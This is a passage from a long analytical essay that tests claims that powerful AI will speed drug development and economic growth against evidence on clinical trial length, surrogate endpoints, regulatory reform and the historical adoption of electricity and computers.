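Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the length of its trial. AI may well raise the chance of success, but a trial lasts just as long when everyone is confident in the drug. Somebody still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfy unclear regulatory requirements, ship temperature-sensitive vials to hospitals in several states, and wait for the outcome.

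The distinction is sound, but it does not quite answer Amodei, whose argument was about a third quantity, the size of the effect. A drug can be almost certain to work but have such a small effect that its trial must still be enormous. A small trial would be enough for a drug that is unlikely to work but would cure nearly everyone if it did.

A higher chance of success can also save time indirectly. Companies finish Phase II before starting Phase III largely because they don't want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug that is likely to fail. If failure were rare, they could overlap the phases, as the makers of COVID vaccines did in 2020. Raising the success rate from one drug in ten to one in two would also cut the average number of attempts needed to find a working drug from ten to two. If researchers have to learn from each failure before they try again, patients might get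 a cure decades earlier, even though each trial would take as long as before.

The physician Peter Attia, using figures that are about a decade old, attributes 40 to 50% of drug failures to a lack of the expected effect. A model that predicted only efficacy would not address the rest. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* reports that Goldman Sachs looked at roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI and put their overall success rate at about 10%, against 6% historically. The bank expects AI to take about three years off a process that lasts 10 to 15, which would still leave it far longer than one year. About half of the saving comes from the earliest discovery work, and much of the rest from faster recruitment and data analysis. This forecast is for present-day AI, not Amodei's powerful AI.

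Teslo doubts that AI can get close to certainty without many more human trials. Most of the AI systems used in drug development learn mainly from data on animals and cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to people. Better predictions need human data, which come from trials. *Clinic-in-the-Loop* gives the example of CAR-T, a treatment that uses engineered cells to attack cancer. The first versions killed tumour cells very well in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. Small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, showed that the engineered cells reached the blood and recognised the cancer but then faded away. Researchers added a second activation signal, and in a study published in 2011 the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in the body and lasted for months.

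The first approval followed in 2017, based on a Phase II trial in which 82% of the treated children and young adults went into complete remission. Five-year survival in this group rose from 10–20% to 55–60%. Amodei can fairly cite this as a case where a large effect made a huge Phase III trial unnecessary. But the approval came after nearly two decades of studies in patients. More intelligence might have shortened that period, because immunologists had long known that T cells need a second signal. Some of the studies might still have been needed, since the size of the response surprised even the researchers who designed the treatment.

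### Osteoporosis: reliable drugs and enormous trials

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones and mainly affects women after menopause. Researchers can already predict well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people by testing them on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. Osteoporosis drugs therefore succeed in Phase III 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. AI is supposed to make similar predictions possible for other diseases.

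Only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development, though one would expect more interest from companies. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, and they depend on falls and age as well as bone strength. Trials therefore have to be large and long. A Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

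The event formula gives a similar result. Suppose a trial enrolls 12,000 people, half of them on the drug, and 2% of untreated people have a fracture each year. If the drug prevents a fifth of fractures, about 216 occur each year, and the trial takes 2.9 years to reach the required 630. If the drug prevents half, the trial needs only 65 fractures, which takes a little over four months.

In theory, a much stronger drug would shorten even this trial. The rat model does not test that possibility, because it helps researchers pick drugs that work rather than make drugs work better. But bone takes time to strengthen, so even a much stronger drug would prevent few fractures in the first four months. A new drug also has to beat existing treatment. The better the existing drugs are, the smaller the remaining difference, and the larger the trial needed to detect it.

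Teslo blames the lack of investment in osteoporosis drugs on the cost of proving a benefit, but companies might avoid the market simply because several effective drugs are now cheap generics. Evidence from one disease isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The rising cost of a new drug

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. At that rate, research spending per new drug rises about 100-fold in 60 years.

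Laboratory tools improved enormously over the same period. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from The Century of Biology, points out that the cost of reading DNA collapsed, yet regulators still approve only about 50 new drugs a year. Its author, who invests in young biotechnology companies, agrees with Teslo that the rising cost of human trials is the main cause. For example, he cites a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who says a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost $500,000.

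Published estimates of the cost of developing a new drug run from $161 million to $4.54 billion, depending mostly on whether they count failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. A 2024 report for the US health department attributed about 68% of out-of-pocket spending to the three phases of human trials and only 7% to the work before them. Most of the rest goes on studies after approval. On those figures, if the work before trials were free, out-of-pocket spending would fall by 7%. Doubling the share of drugs that succeed would save far more, because there would be about half as many failures to pay for per approved drug.

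That is the best economic case for AI in drug design, but earlier technologies also raised success rates. The Century of Biology reports that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports them, and that biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, succeed about twice as often as conventional drugs. The investor sees this as grounds for hope, but it could equally be a warning, because Eroom's law continued despite these gains. However, the law concerns the cost of developing drugs, not the time it takes, so it does not show that trials have become slower.

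### What long trials do to investment

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013), the economists Eric Budish and Heidi Williams and the patent law specialist Benjamin Roin tried to measure whether long trials deter research. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2015.

They start with two prostate cancer trials. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of about 13 months, and took three years. The other treated men whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of nine years, and took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

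To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues collected cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 from a national registry. They divided cancers by organ and by how far the disease had spread, giving 201 patient groups, and matched each group to its five-year survival rate. Survival is a good guide to the length of a trial because cancer trials usually have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes years when most patients survive for years.

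Cancers with lower survival rates had more trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant organs, where five-year survival was about 10%, compared with just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where it was about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

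There could be an innocent explanation, since early cancers may be scientifically harder to treat, or dying patients may want new drugs more. To check, the study needed cancers that patients survive for a long time but for which researchers can test drugs quickly.

For leukaemias and lymphomas, the main blood cancers, regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier biological sign that stands in for survival. Doctors can count blood cells within months and see whether the cancer is in remission. In a sample of 39 drug approvals, surrogate endpoints supported 92% of those for blood cancers and 53% of the others. If less deadly cancers have fewer trials because those trials take longer, the pattern should disappear for blood cancers. It did disappear, as the least deadly blood cancers did not have fewer trials than the deadliest.

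Budish and colleagues also checked whether blood cancers had more trials because they were easier or more popular to study. If so, blood cancers should have had more trials even among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, but there they had about as many as other cancers. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports a matching pattern in survival between 1973 and 2003. Survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were mostly among the deadliest.

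At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers. Teslo and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, both describe this as 112% more private investment, but the figure counts trials by all sponsors. The registry lists no sponsor for about half of its trials, and three quarters of the rest had public money. A separate comparison suggests that companies are less patient than public sponsors, since long trials deterred both but deterred companies significantly more.

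Patents explain part of this. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies normally file before human trials start, so each year of testing costs them roughly a year of protected sales. (The law gives back some of that time.) If a drug reaches the market *t* years after the patent, and the company values next year's money at β times this year's, then the value of its protected sales is proportional to

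(β^*t* − β^20)/(1 − β).

With β at 0.9, reducing *t* from eight years to seven raises this value by 15%, while increasing it to 15 years cuts the value by almost three quarters. An AI that doubled the drug's chance of success would not make up for that loss.

My value for β is only illustrative, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the study's estimate. According to Teslo, Budish and colleagues estimate that reaching the market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%.

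They also estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, because of the missing research. This estimate is much less reliable than the comparison with blood cancers. It assumes that other cancers would have responded to shorter trials as blood cancers did, and that the extra trials would have found drugs that worked. The study also could not separate the effect of patents from that of ordinary corporate impatience. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that companies were not doing anything wrong, given the incentives they face.

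The study implies that AI's effect depends on whether it shortens trials or only improves drug design. If Amodei is right that trials will get shorter, companies will also start more of them, so progress will speed up for two reasons. If only drug design improves, companies will apply their new abilities to diseases with quick endpoints, as Teslo predicts. Each drug that keeps cancer patients alive longer also slows the next trial if that trial has to wait for deaths, so the last part of a 95% cut in cancer deaths would probably take the longest to test.

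### Can a blood test replace the wait?

Surrogate endpoints can shorten trials, but regulators already use them widely. They supported 48% of American drug approvals in 1995–97 and 60% in 2015–17, according to AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*, and 94% of cancer approvals in 2020. The difference between blood cancers and other cancers has therefore probably narrowed since Budish and colleagues collected their data. Cancer research has also already saved much of the time that surrogates can save.

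Saving some of that time made the results less reliable. For example, levels of the protein PSA rise as prostate cancer grows, but the protein does not cause the growth, so a drug could lower PSA without helping anyone live longer. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that only a third of trials in these diseases used overall survival as their main endpoint, and warned that the time until a tumour grows is often a poor substitute. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed cancer drugs that regulators had approved early on such evidence. After more than five years, 41% had not improved survival or quality of life in later trials. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* disputes how the study judged those drugs.

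AI could help by searching old trials for markers that actually predict how patients fare. Teslo agrees, but points to the 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis. She says it took so long because the regulatory process was slow and opaque, different companies held the trial data, and nobody had much reason to pay for combining them, rather than because of the science. Williams told The ASCO Post why companies lack that incentive. Once one company has proved that a surrogate marker works, all its competitors can use it too. An AI developer or a government could pay instead, which makes this bottleneck look easier to remove than most.

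### Which trials would get shorter

A large effect shortens a trial most when it shows quickly, as it can in many infections, advanced cancers, and conditions such as obesity, where doctors can measure the result within months. If a drug for one of these worked as well as Amodei hopes, its main trial could plausibly fit into a year, though preparation and review would take additional time.

Trials that measure heart attacks or fractures fall in between. They need fewer events to show that a powerful drug works, but only if it acts fast and is much better than what patients already take. In trials for early cancers or Alzheimer's prevention, people may have to take the drug years before the disease would have appeared. Without a trustworthy surrogate endpoint, most of the wait would remain even if the drug were perfect.

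Ageing is the hardest case, because even a very effective drug would show little effect at first. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years of age. A drug that halved the speed of ageing from 65 onwards would stretch that doubling time to 16 years. After one year, people on the drug would die at a rate only 4% below that of untreated people of the same age. The gap would be 20% after five years and 35% after ten.

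If 10,000 people joined the trial at 65, when about 1.5% die each year, researchers would need about seven years to show that the drug postpones death, according to the event formula. With 100,000 people, they would need about three and a half years. If the drug slowed ageing by only a tenth, the 10,000-person trial would take more than 15 years. Teslo's estimate of "decades" is too pessimistic for the drug that Amodei imagines, but about right for one with a modest effect. Amodei's 5 to 10 years would allow perhaps one trial of 10,000 people, or two of 100,000, with little time to learn from the results.

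Amodei acknowledges the difficulty and guesses that ageing research most needs a reliable biomarker, one that still tracks health after researchers start designing drugs to change it. With such a marker, a trial might take months. But researchers would first have to show that drugs that improve the marker also postpone death, which requires at least one long trial of the kind the marker is supposed to replace.

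## Case histories and regulatory comparisons: how fast can approval and delivery go?

In the 2024 interview with Patel, Cowen guessed that with AI, a drug that might have taken 20 years will come in 10, with clinical trials and regulation still to get through at the end. He said this will make an immense difference over time but won't feel revolutionary for a long while.

Cowen concedes more here than he seems to. Testing and review take 10.5 years on average, so a drug that takes 20 years spends about nine and a half of them in the laboratory first. If testing and review stay the same, AI would have to cut those laboratory years to almost nothing to get the total down to roughly ten. Amodei thinks testing and review could take about one year for a very good drug, so he and Cowen disagree mostly about how much the decade between the first human trial and approval can be shortened.

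### COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's main example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which he says took nine months to approve. These are the dates for Moderna's:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a dose |
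| 27 July 2020 | Phase III begins |
| 18 December 2020 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use |
| 19 April 2021 | Every American adult is eligible for a COVID vaccine |
| 31 January 2022 | The FDA grants full approval |

The vaccine received emergency authorisation eleven months after it was designed and nine months after the first volunteer received it. The design took only two days because researchers had already spent years on mRNA and on related coronaviruses.

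Moderna still had to run a large randomised trial of its COVID vaccine. Half of the roughly 30,000 participants got two injections of the vaccine four weeks apart, and the other half got a placebo. Of the 196 who fell ill with COVID, 185 were in the placebo group. Moderna saved time by starting each phase before the previous one had finished, and the US government paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The FDA then reviewed the application in 18 days. It asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose, much less than it requires for full approval.

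Amodei wrote that the vaccines "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months", but did not explain how. In theory, it is just about possible. If all 30,000 volunteers had received their first dose on the same day, the trial would have started counting illnesses on day 42, two weeks after the second dose. At the infection rate in Moderna's trial, about 44 people in the placebo group and three in the vaccinated group would have fallen ill by day 61, which would have been convincing. But Moderna would have needed to know the right dose in advance, have all the vaccine in stock and enrol everybody at once, and the FDA would have had to give up its two months of follow-up. The other option was to approve the vaccine on antibody levels, but two months after the first injection, Moderna had results for the antibodies that block the virus from only eight people.

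The longer trial didn't reveal every danger either. Doctors didn't recognise the risk of heart inflammation, mainly in young men, until 2021, after millions of injections.

Most companies can't afford to overlap trial phases as Moderna did when a government paid in advance. Only 29% of drugs pass Phase II, so a company that always started Phase III before seeing the Phase II results would pay for about 3.4 Phase III trials for each one it would have run if it had waited. If AI raised the pass rate to 80%, that number would fall to 1.25.

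The pandemic also provided thousands of willing volunteers, a guaranteed buyer and a disease common enough to produce trial results within weeks. And people remember the vaccines that worked, not failures like the first COVID vaccine from the German company CureVac. It used mRNA too, but it prevented only about half of illnesses, and the company withdrew it in 2021.

Britain's RECOVERY trial may be a better guide to ordinary medicine, because its best-known success was an old, cheap drug. *Cure all diseases*, a Works in Progress essay on medical innovation, reports that within a few months of the pandemic's start, the trial found that dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Researchers recruited patients through the National Health Service, with simple consent forms and streamlined ethical approval, and tested more than a dozen drugs in one trial. They got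 a fast answer without a miracle drug, though it helped that deaths from COVID came within weeks. This is stronger evidence for reforming trials than for Amodei's idea that better drugs will speed them up.

### After the vaccine exists

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine out to everyone. That is about right for rich countries, but in the poorest countries, fewer than one person in five had received a first dose by mid-2022.

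Amodei called polio the most difficult case. Doctors have had a vaccine since 1955, and the worldwide eradication campaign began in 1988. Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), though Amodei placed the remaining struggle in the remotest corners of Africa. Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, counted 52 cases worldwide in 2025. There had been another 48 by 24 October 2026, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 42 of them, twice its total for all of 2025, and its health authorities blame the rise on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan.

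Polio is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks. Pakistan's cases fell 99.8%, from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025, according to Herriman's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026*. For most diseases, that would count as success. Preventing the remaining cases is expensive because health workers have to keep vaccinating everyone else. Pakistan's four large campaigns in 2026 reached more than 45 million children, many of them several times. Amodei did not predict eradication everywhere, which he wrote would depend on poverty and inequality.

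The time it took is a bigger problem for him, because Pakistan needed three decades and he hopes that half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years. Cowen gave Patel an example simpler than a vaccine: most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although "the intelligence required for that is not scarce".

The malaria vaccine also counts against the claim that good medicines generally reach people. Works in Progress reports that researchers developed it in the 1990s but struggled to fund testing at every stage, because the families who needed it could not pay much. Children got it only a few years ago, and millions died in the meantime. The delay was in testing, not delivery, so it does not strictly contradict Amodei's statement that medicines get used "once developed".

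Economists have a remedy for this bottleneck, the advance market commitment, in which donors promise to buy a future vaccine at a set price if it proves safe and effective. Several governments and philanthropists did this in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection of the lungs and brain. Several companies developed the vaccines, which have saved an estimated 700,000 young children. More intelligence might help design such schemes, but donors would still have to fund them.

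### Twelve years to accept a bone scan

Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, but getting the FDA to formally accept it as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials took from 2013 to December 2025. IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, a case study that Teslo describes as her own, divides that delay into two roughly equal parts.

The project, called SABRE, spent its first five years collecting and analysing data from old trials. It needed no new experiments, but the data belonged to many companies, some of which had since merged or sold the drugs, and the academics had to find each dataset and negotiate for it. They did this alongside their normal jobs, with about $2 million for the whole project, some of it from the National Dairy Council. A single Phase III osteoporosis trial can cost 250 times as much. They eventually obtained data from 52 trials with more than 160,000 participants, according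 to UCSF, where one of the project's leaders works.

The regulatory process took the other seven years. SABRE sent the FDA its first letter in 2018, and the agency accepted a full plan in 2022. In March 2024 the FDA promised a ruling within ten months, according to the society of bone researchers (ASBMR, 2024), but the ruling took 21 months.

AI could have shortened the first part by tracing datasets, drafting contracts and cleaning the data, though the companies would still have had to agree. It could have done less to shorten the second part. Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to go through a new programme, so later ones may move faster, but the only other biomarker formally submitted before 2025 has also taken a long time.

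The FDA had reason to be careful. Doctors once tried fluoride as a treatment for osteoporosis. It made bones denser but did not prevent fractures, because the new bone was more brittle. A model trained only on bone scans would have predicted that the treatment worked.

The gain in time is also smaller than it sounds. IFP expected trials using the new endpoint to take less than 18 months. But FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months, and says traditional fracture trials take two to five years. A company might therefore save three years or hardly any time. It will certainly save money, because IFP estimates that 500 to 1,000 patients will be enough.

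### Rentosertib: eleven years with AI

The first Phase III trial of a drug made with generative AI began in September 2026, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

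Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's plan for the remaining steps. Together with the earlier dates, it comes to this:

| Step | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| From target to first volunteer | End of 2019 to November 2021 | 1 year 11 months |
| Early trials and preparation for Phase III | To September 2026 | 4 years 10 months |
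| Recruiting patients for Phase III | To November 2028 | 2 years 2 months |
| Following the last patients and analysing results | To December 2029 | 1 year 1 month |
| Preparing the application | To March 2030 | 3 months |
| Regulatory review | To September 2030 | 6 months |
| Total | | 10 years 9 months |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company needs 9 to 18 months to develop a drug candidate from scratch. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said. Even with discovery this fast, the total time is close to Cowen's ten years.

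The longest remaining step is recruitment. Insilico wants to recruit 320 patients from about 50 hospitals in 26 months, or one patient per hospital every four months. Recruiting twice as fast would save 13 months, more than twice as much as same-day regulatory approval would. AI can probably help by searching medical records for suitable patients, although they still have to agree to take part and live near a participating hospital.

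The drug looks promising. In the Phase IIa trial, patients who took 60 mg a day could breathe out 98.4 ml more air after 12 weeks, Insilico Medicine reports. Existing drugs can only slow the decline in lung function, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided into four groups. Several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade, as *AI Meets IPF*, an article about the trial, points out. September 2030 is therefore the approval date if everything goes well.

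Rentosertib was designed with the AI of 2019 to 2021, so it is weak evidence of how well powerful AI could design drugs. It is better evidence that the trial system gives no special treatment to a drug that AI found quickly. Even so, it is the furthest along of many AI-designed candidates, and a typical one may never reach Phase III.

None of these cases can establish how much time different rules would save. COVID was an emergency, Amodei chose polio because it was the hardest example he could think of, and Teslo chose bone density because it went badly. Nobody can send the same drug through two regulatory systems and compare the results, so economists need a change in the rules that affected many drugs.

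### What faster review did

In 1992, a US law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use them to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA had to meet review deadlines. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one over the following decade. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As a worst case for safety, they attributed to the law the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, which came to about 56,000 years of life lost.

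That same year, however, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems after approval than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the problems came from rushing to meet a deadline, which is different from having enough reviewers to work quickly.

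The law also offers a possible answer to Cowen's worry about the rate of drug approval. If companies sent the FDA 500 good drugs a year and it could handle only 50, about as many as it approves now, 2,250 would be waiting after five years. But each application brings a fee of more than $4 million, which would pay for many reviewers. AI could do some of their reading, though Congress would still have to let the agency grow.

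Faster review has limited benefits, however, because review takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years. Abolishing it would shorten the process by 12%.

### Looser rules for trials

Teslo wants to speed up trials, starting with the small early ones. In the United States, a company needs an ethics board's approval to test a new drug on people and must also apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. In Australia, the ethics committee also reviews the science, and for most early trials the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Teslo writes that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, but the figure is rough because it comes from informal interviews with people in the industry. Insilico gave rentosertib to its first volunteers in Australia.

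For a single drug, this would save a few months out of ten years. The time saved matters more when researchers have to learn from one small trial before designing the next. If each trial takes six months to set up and a year to run, researchers can complete six in a row in ten years. Halving the set-up time would let them complete eight. Teslo would keep closer FDA control over risky treatments such as new gene therapies.

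The FDA has changed several of its rules since 2025. In April 2025 it announced plans to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs. In June it created a voucher that promises selected companies a decision within one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that one pivotal trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. Companies often run the two trials side by side, so this saves more money than time. Of the FDA's recent changes, only the bone-density ruling shortens the wait for a trial's outcome, and it applies to a single disease.

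Changing the FDA's rules may not be enough, because companies add delays of their own. Works in Progress reports that about a third of trial costs come from checking every data point against paper records, which companies do for fear of rejection even though the FDA advises against it. The time from the start of trials to approval has grown from about six years in the 1970s to eight or nine in the 2010s. Returning to the 1970s pace would be a big improvement, saving two or three years, but approval would still take about six.

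### Amodei's reply

By February 2026, Amodei was worried about the same bottleneck as Cowen. He told Patel that AI will greatly speed up drug discovery and that "the pipeline will get jammed up" because regulators are not prepared for so many new drugs. He wants the FDA to approve drugs faster, and argued that many of its procedures date from "an era of drugs that barely work" and might not be needed for new drugs whose safety and benefits are obvious.

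Cowen and Teslo would agree with much of this, but it makes Amodei's earlier estimate of about a year per drug look less reliable. If the pipeline backs up, drugs will wait longer than a year, so his timetable depends on reform happening soon.

Amodei is fairly relaxed about this in rich countries. He said regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and could make a lot of money. His example was the sale of advanced chips to China, which continues even though he thinks the case against it is clear. He worries more about poor countries, where markets work badly, and said Anthropic is working with philanthropists who deliver medicine there.

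The chip example is not a close match. Chip makers had to persuade the government not to block a product they were already selling, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug until it has persuaded regulators to approve it. For decades, drug companies have had billions of dollars at stake in faster approval, yet trials have become slower.

The bone-density project suggests that commercial pressure works better for a single company's drug than for a reform that would help the whole industry. In July 2025, while SABRE was still waiting for its ruling, the FDA let Entera Bio use bone density in the main trial of its own osteoporosis drug. Entera was negotiating for a product it wanted to sell, whereas SABRE was trying to change the rule for everybody. That change could save the industry hundreds of millions of dollars per trial, yet SABRE had to ask the dairy council for money. Amodei may well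 be right that regulators will struggle to hold back a particular wonder drug, but the reforms he wants are more like SABRE's, since every company would benefit from them and none has much reason to pay.

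## The record of adoption: how quickly inventions and ideas become growth

Approval is the last big obstacle for many drugs, because a doctor can prescribe a new pill without changing much else. Most inventions are harder to adopt, because firms have to buy equipment, retrain staff and sometimes rebuild their premises. Economists who study this process usually find that it takes decades. Cowen, who relies on their work, told Patel in 2024 that he trusts AI experts on how capable AI will become, but that on the spread of new technologies "the people who do AI are basically totally wrong".

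### Electricity in American factories

The standard example is the electric motor. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machines a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how motors then replaced steam engines. The horsepower figures in the table come from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

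| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Horsepower of electric motors in factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 0.5 million |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 million |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 million |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 million |

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

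At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else. In one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Engineers called this unit drive, and it became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

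Replacing steam with electricity saved little money by itself. Driving groups of machines with electric motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the total saving was under 1%. Manufacturers who reorganised their factories around electricity reported much larger gains, often 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, move heavy parts with overhead cranes, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the gains.

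David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that most factories waited to electrify, despite the large gains, mainly because their old plants still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. Other industries also had to change. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to carry motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Power companies had to build bigger stations and longer lines. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

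The effect on productivity took decades to appear. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, when growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Rising wages also contributed to the productivity surge. Before the war, more than a million Europeans had arrived in the United States each year, and when war and then new laws stopped them, labour became expensive. By the early 1920s, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation. The 36 years between the first factory motor and the productivity surge partly reflect American wages, wars and laws, and another country might have electrified faster.

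Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Better-run factories may have electrified first, but the result suggests that national productivity rose late partly because so many owners electrified late.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David replied in 1990, when the microprocessor was about 20 years old, that it was too early for them to show up there. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his comparison with electric light, which only 3% of American homes had at the turn of the 20th century, about 20 years after the invention of the light bulb.

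David seemed to be right. Total factor productivity in American business outside farming grew by about 0.6% a year in the early 1990s and 1.3% a year between 1995 and 1998. But the faster growth faded after roughly a decade, whereas the surge of the 1920s opened an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Computers are a second example of a long delay, but they show that a large gain doesn't always follow.

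Cowen wrote in 2025 that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and that he expects AI to spread faster.

### Cowen's slow half of the economy

Cowen combines the cost disease with an estimate that slow sectors make up half of the American economy, which he reached by adding up a few guesses. He put government consumption at about 18%, health care at almost 20% and education at 6 to 7%, and had no figure for nonprofits. These categories overlap, so the true total is probably below half. A state university, for example, counts as both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits.

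If half the economy keeps growing at only 2% a year, the other half would have to grow by 38% for the whole economy to grow by 20%. Even if the slow part were only a third of the economy, the rest would still have to grow by 29%.

Cowen's 30-year wait for better users of AI could be realistic in these sectors because competition is weak. Factories that kept their steam engines too long eventually lost customers to those that had switched, but a public school or a hospital can use AI badly for decades and stay open. When someone who works on AI doubted this, Cowen suggested sitting in on a faculty senate meeting.

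He makes the same point about a much older technology, clean water in sub-Saharan Africa, where the missing inputs are money, pipes and local governments that can maintain them. That case is extreme, though, because the people who need the water can't pay much for it. American hospitals can pay for AI, but they may not change how they work.

### Do new ideas still raise growth?

Economists have also tried to measure what happens to ideas in general, and Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek of EIG used this research to answer Amodei's "country of geniuses". The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. Perhaps the reason is that each researcher now finds fewer useful ideas, in which case millions of AI researchers are what the economy needs. But if something stops good ideas from raising output, extra researchers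 will help much less.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues concluded in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* explains the equation behind this conclusion:

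productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers.

The equation calculates research productivity from growth and the number of researchers, without counting ideas. If growth stays flat while the number of researchers rises, the calculated productivity falls, even when the real cause is something else, such as firms failing to adopt good ideas. This objection is weaker for computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues could measure the improvement directly.

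Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, split the equation into two links, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. They used patents as a measure of ideas and followed the same firms over time, combining patent records with confidential census records of all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. Goldschlag used the study to answer Amodei.

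| | Late 1970s | Mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Research to ideas: extra patents when a firm spends 10% more on research | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Ideas to growth: extra growth in sales per worker when a firm's stock of patents grows 10 percentage points faster | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |

Neither link has weakened, and if anything both have strengthened. Patents per dollar of research also rose for firms as a whole, but fell among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies relied on.

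Growth has weakened in the part that all patenting firms share, after allowing for each firm's own patents, size and age. This shared growth rose until the early 1990s, then declined, and by the 2010s it was back near its late-1970s level. A firm's own ideas still help it grow, but it seems to get less help from everything else, including other firms' ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may have become better at keeping rivals from using their inventions.

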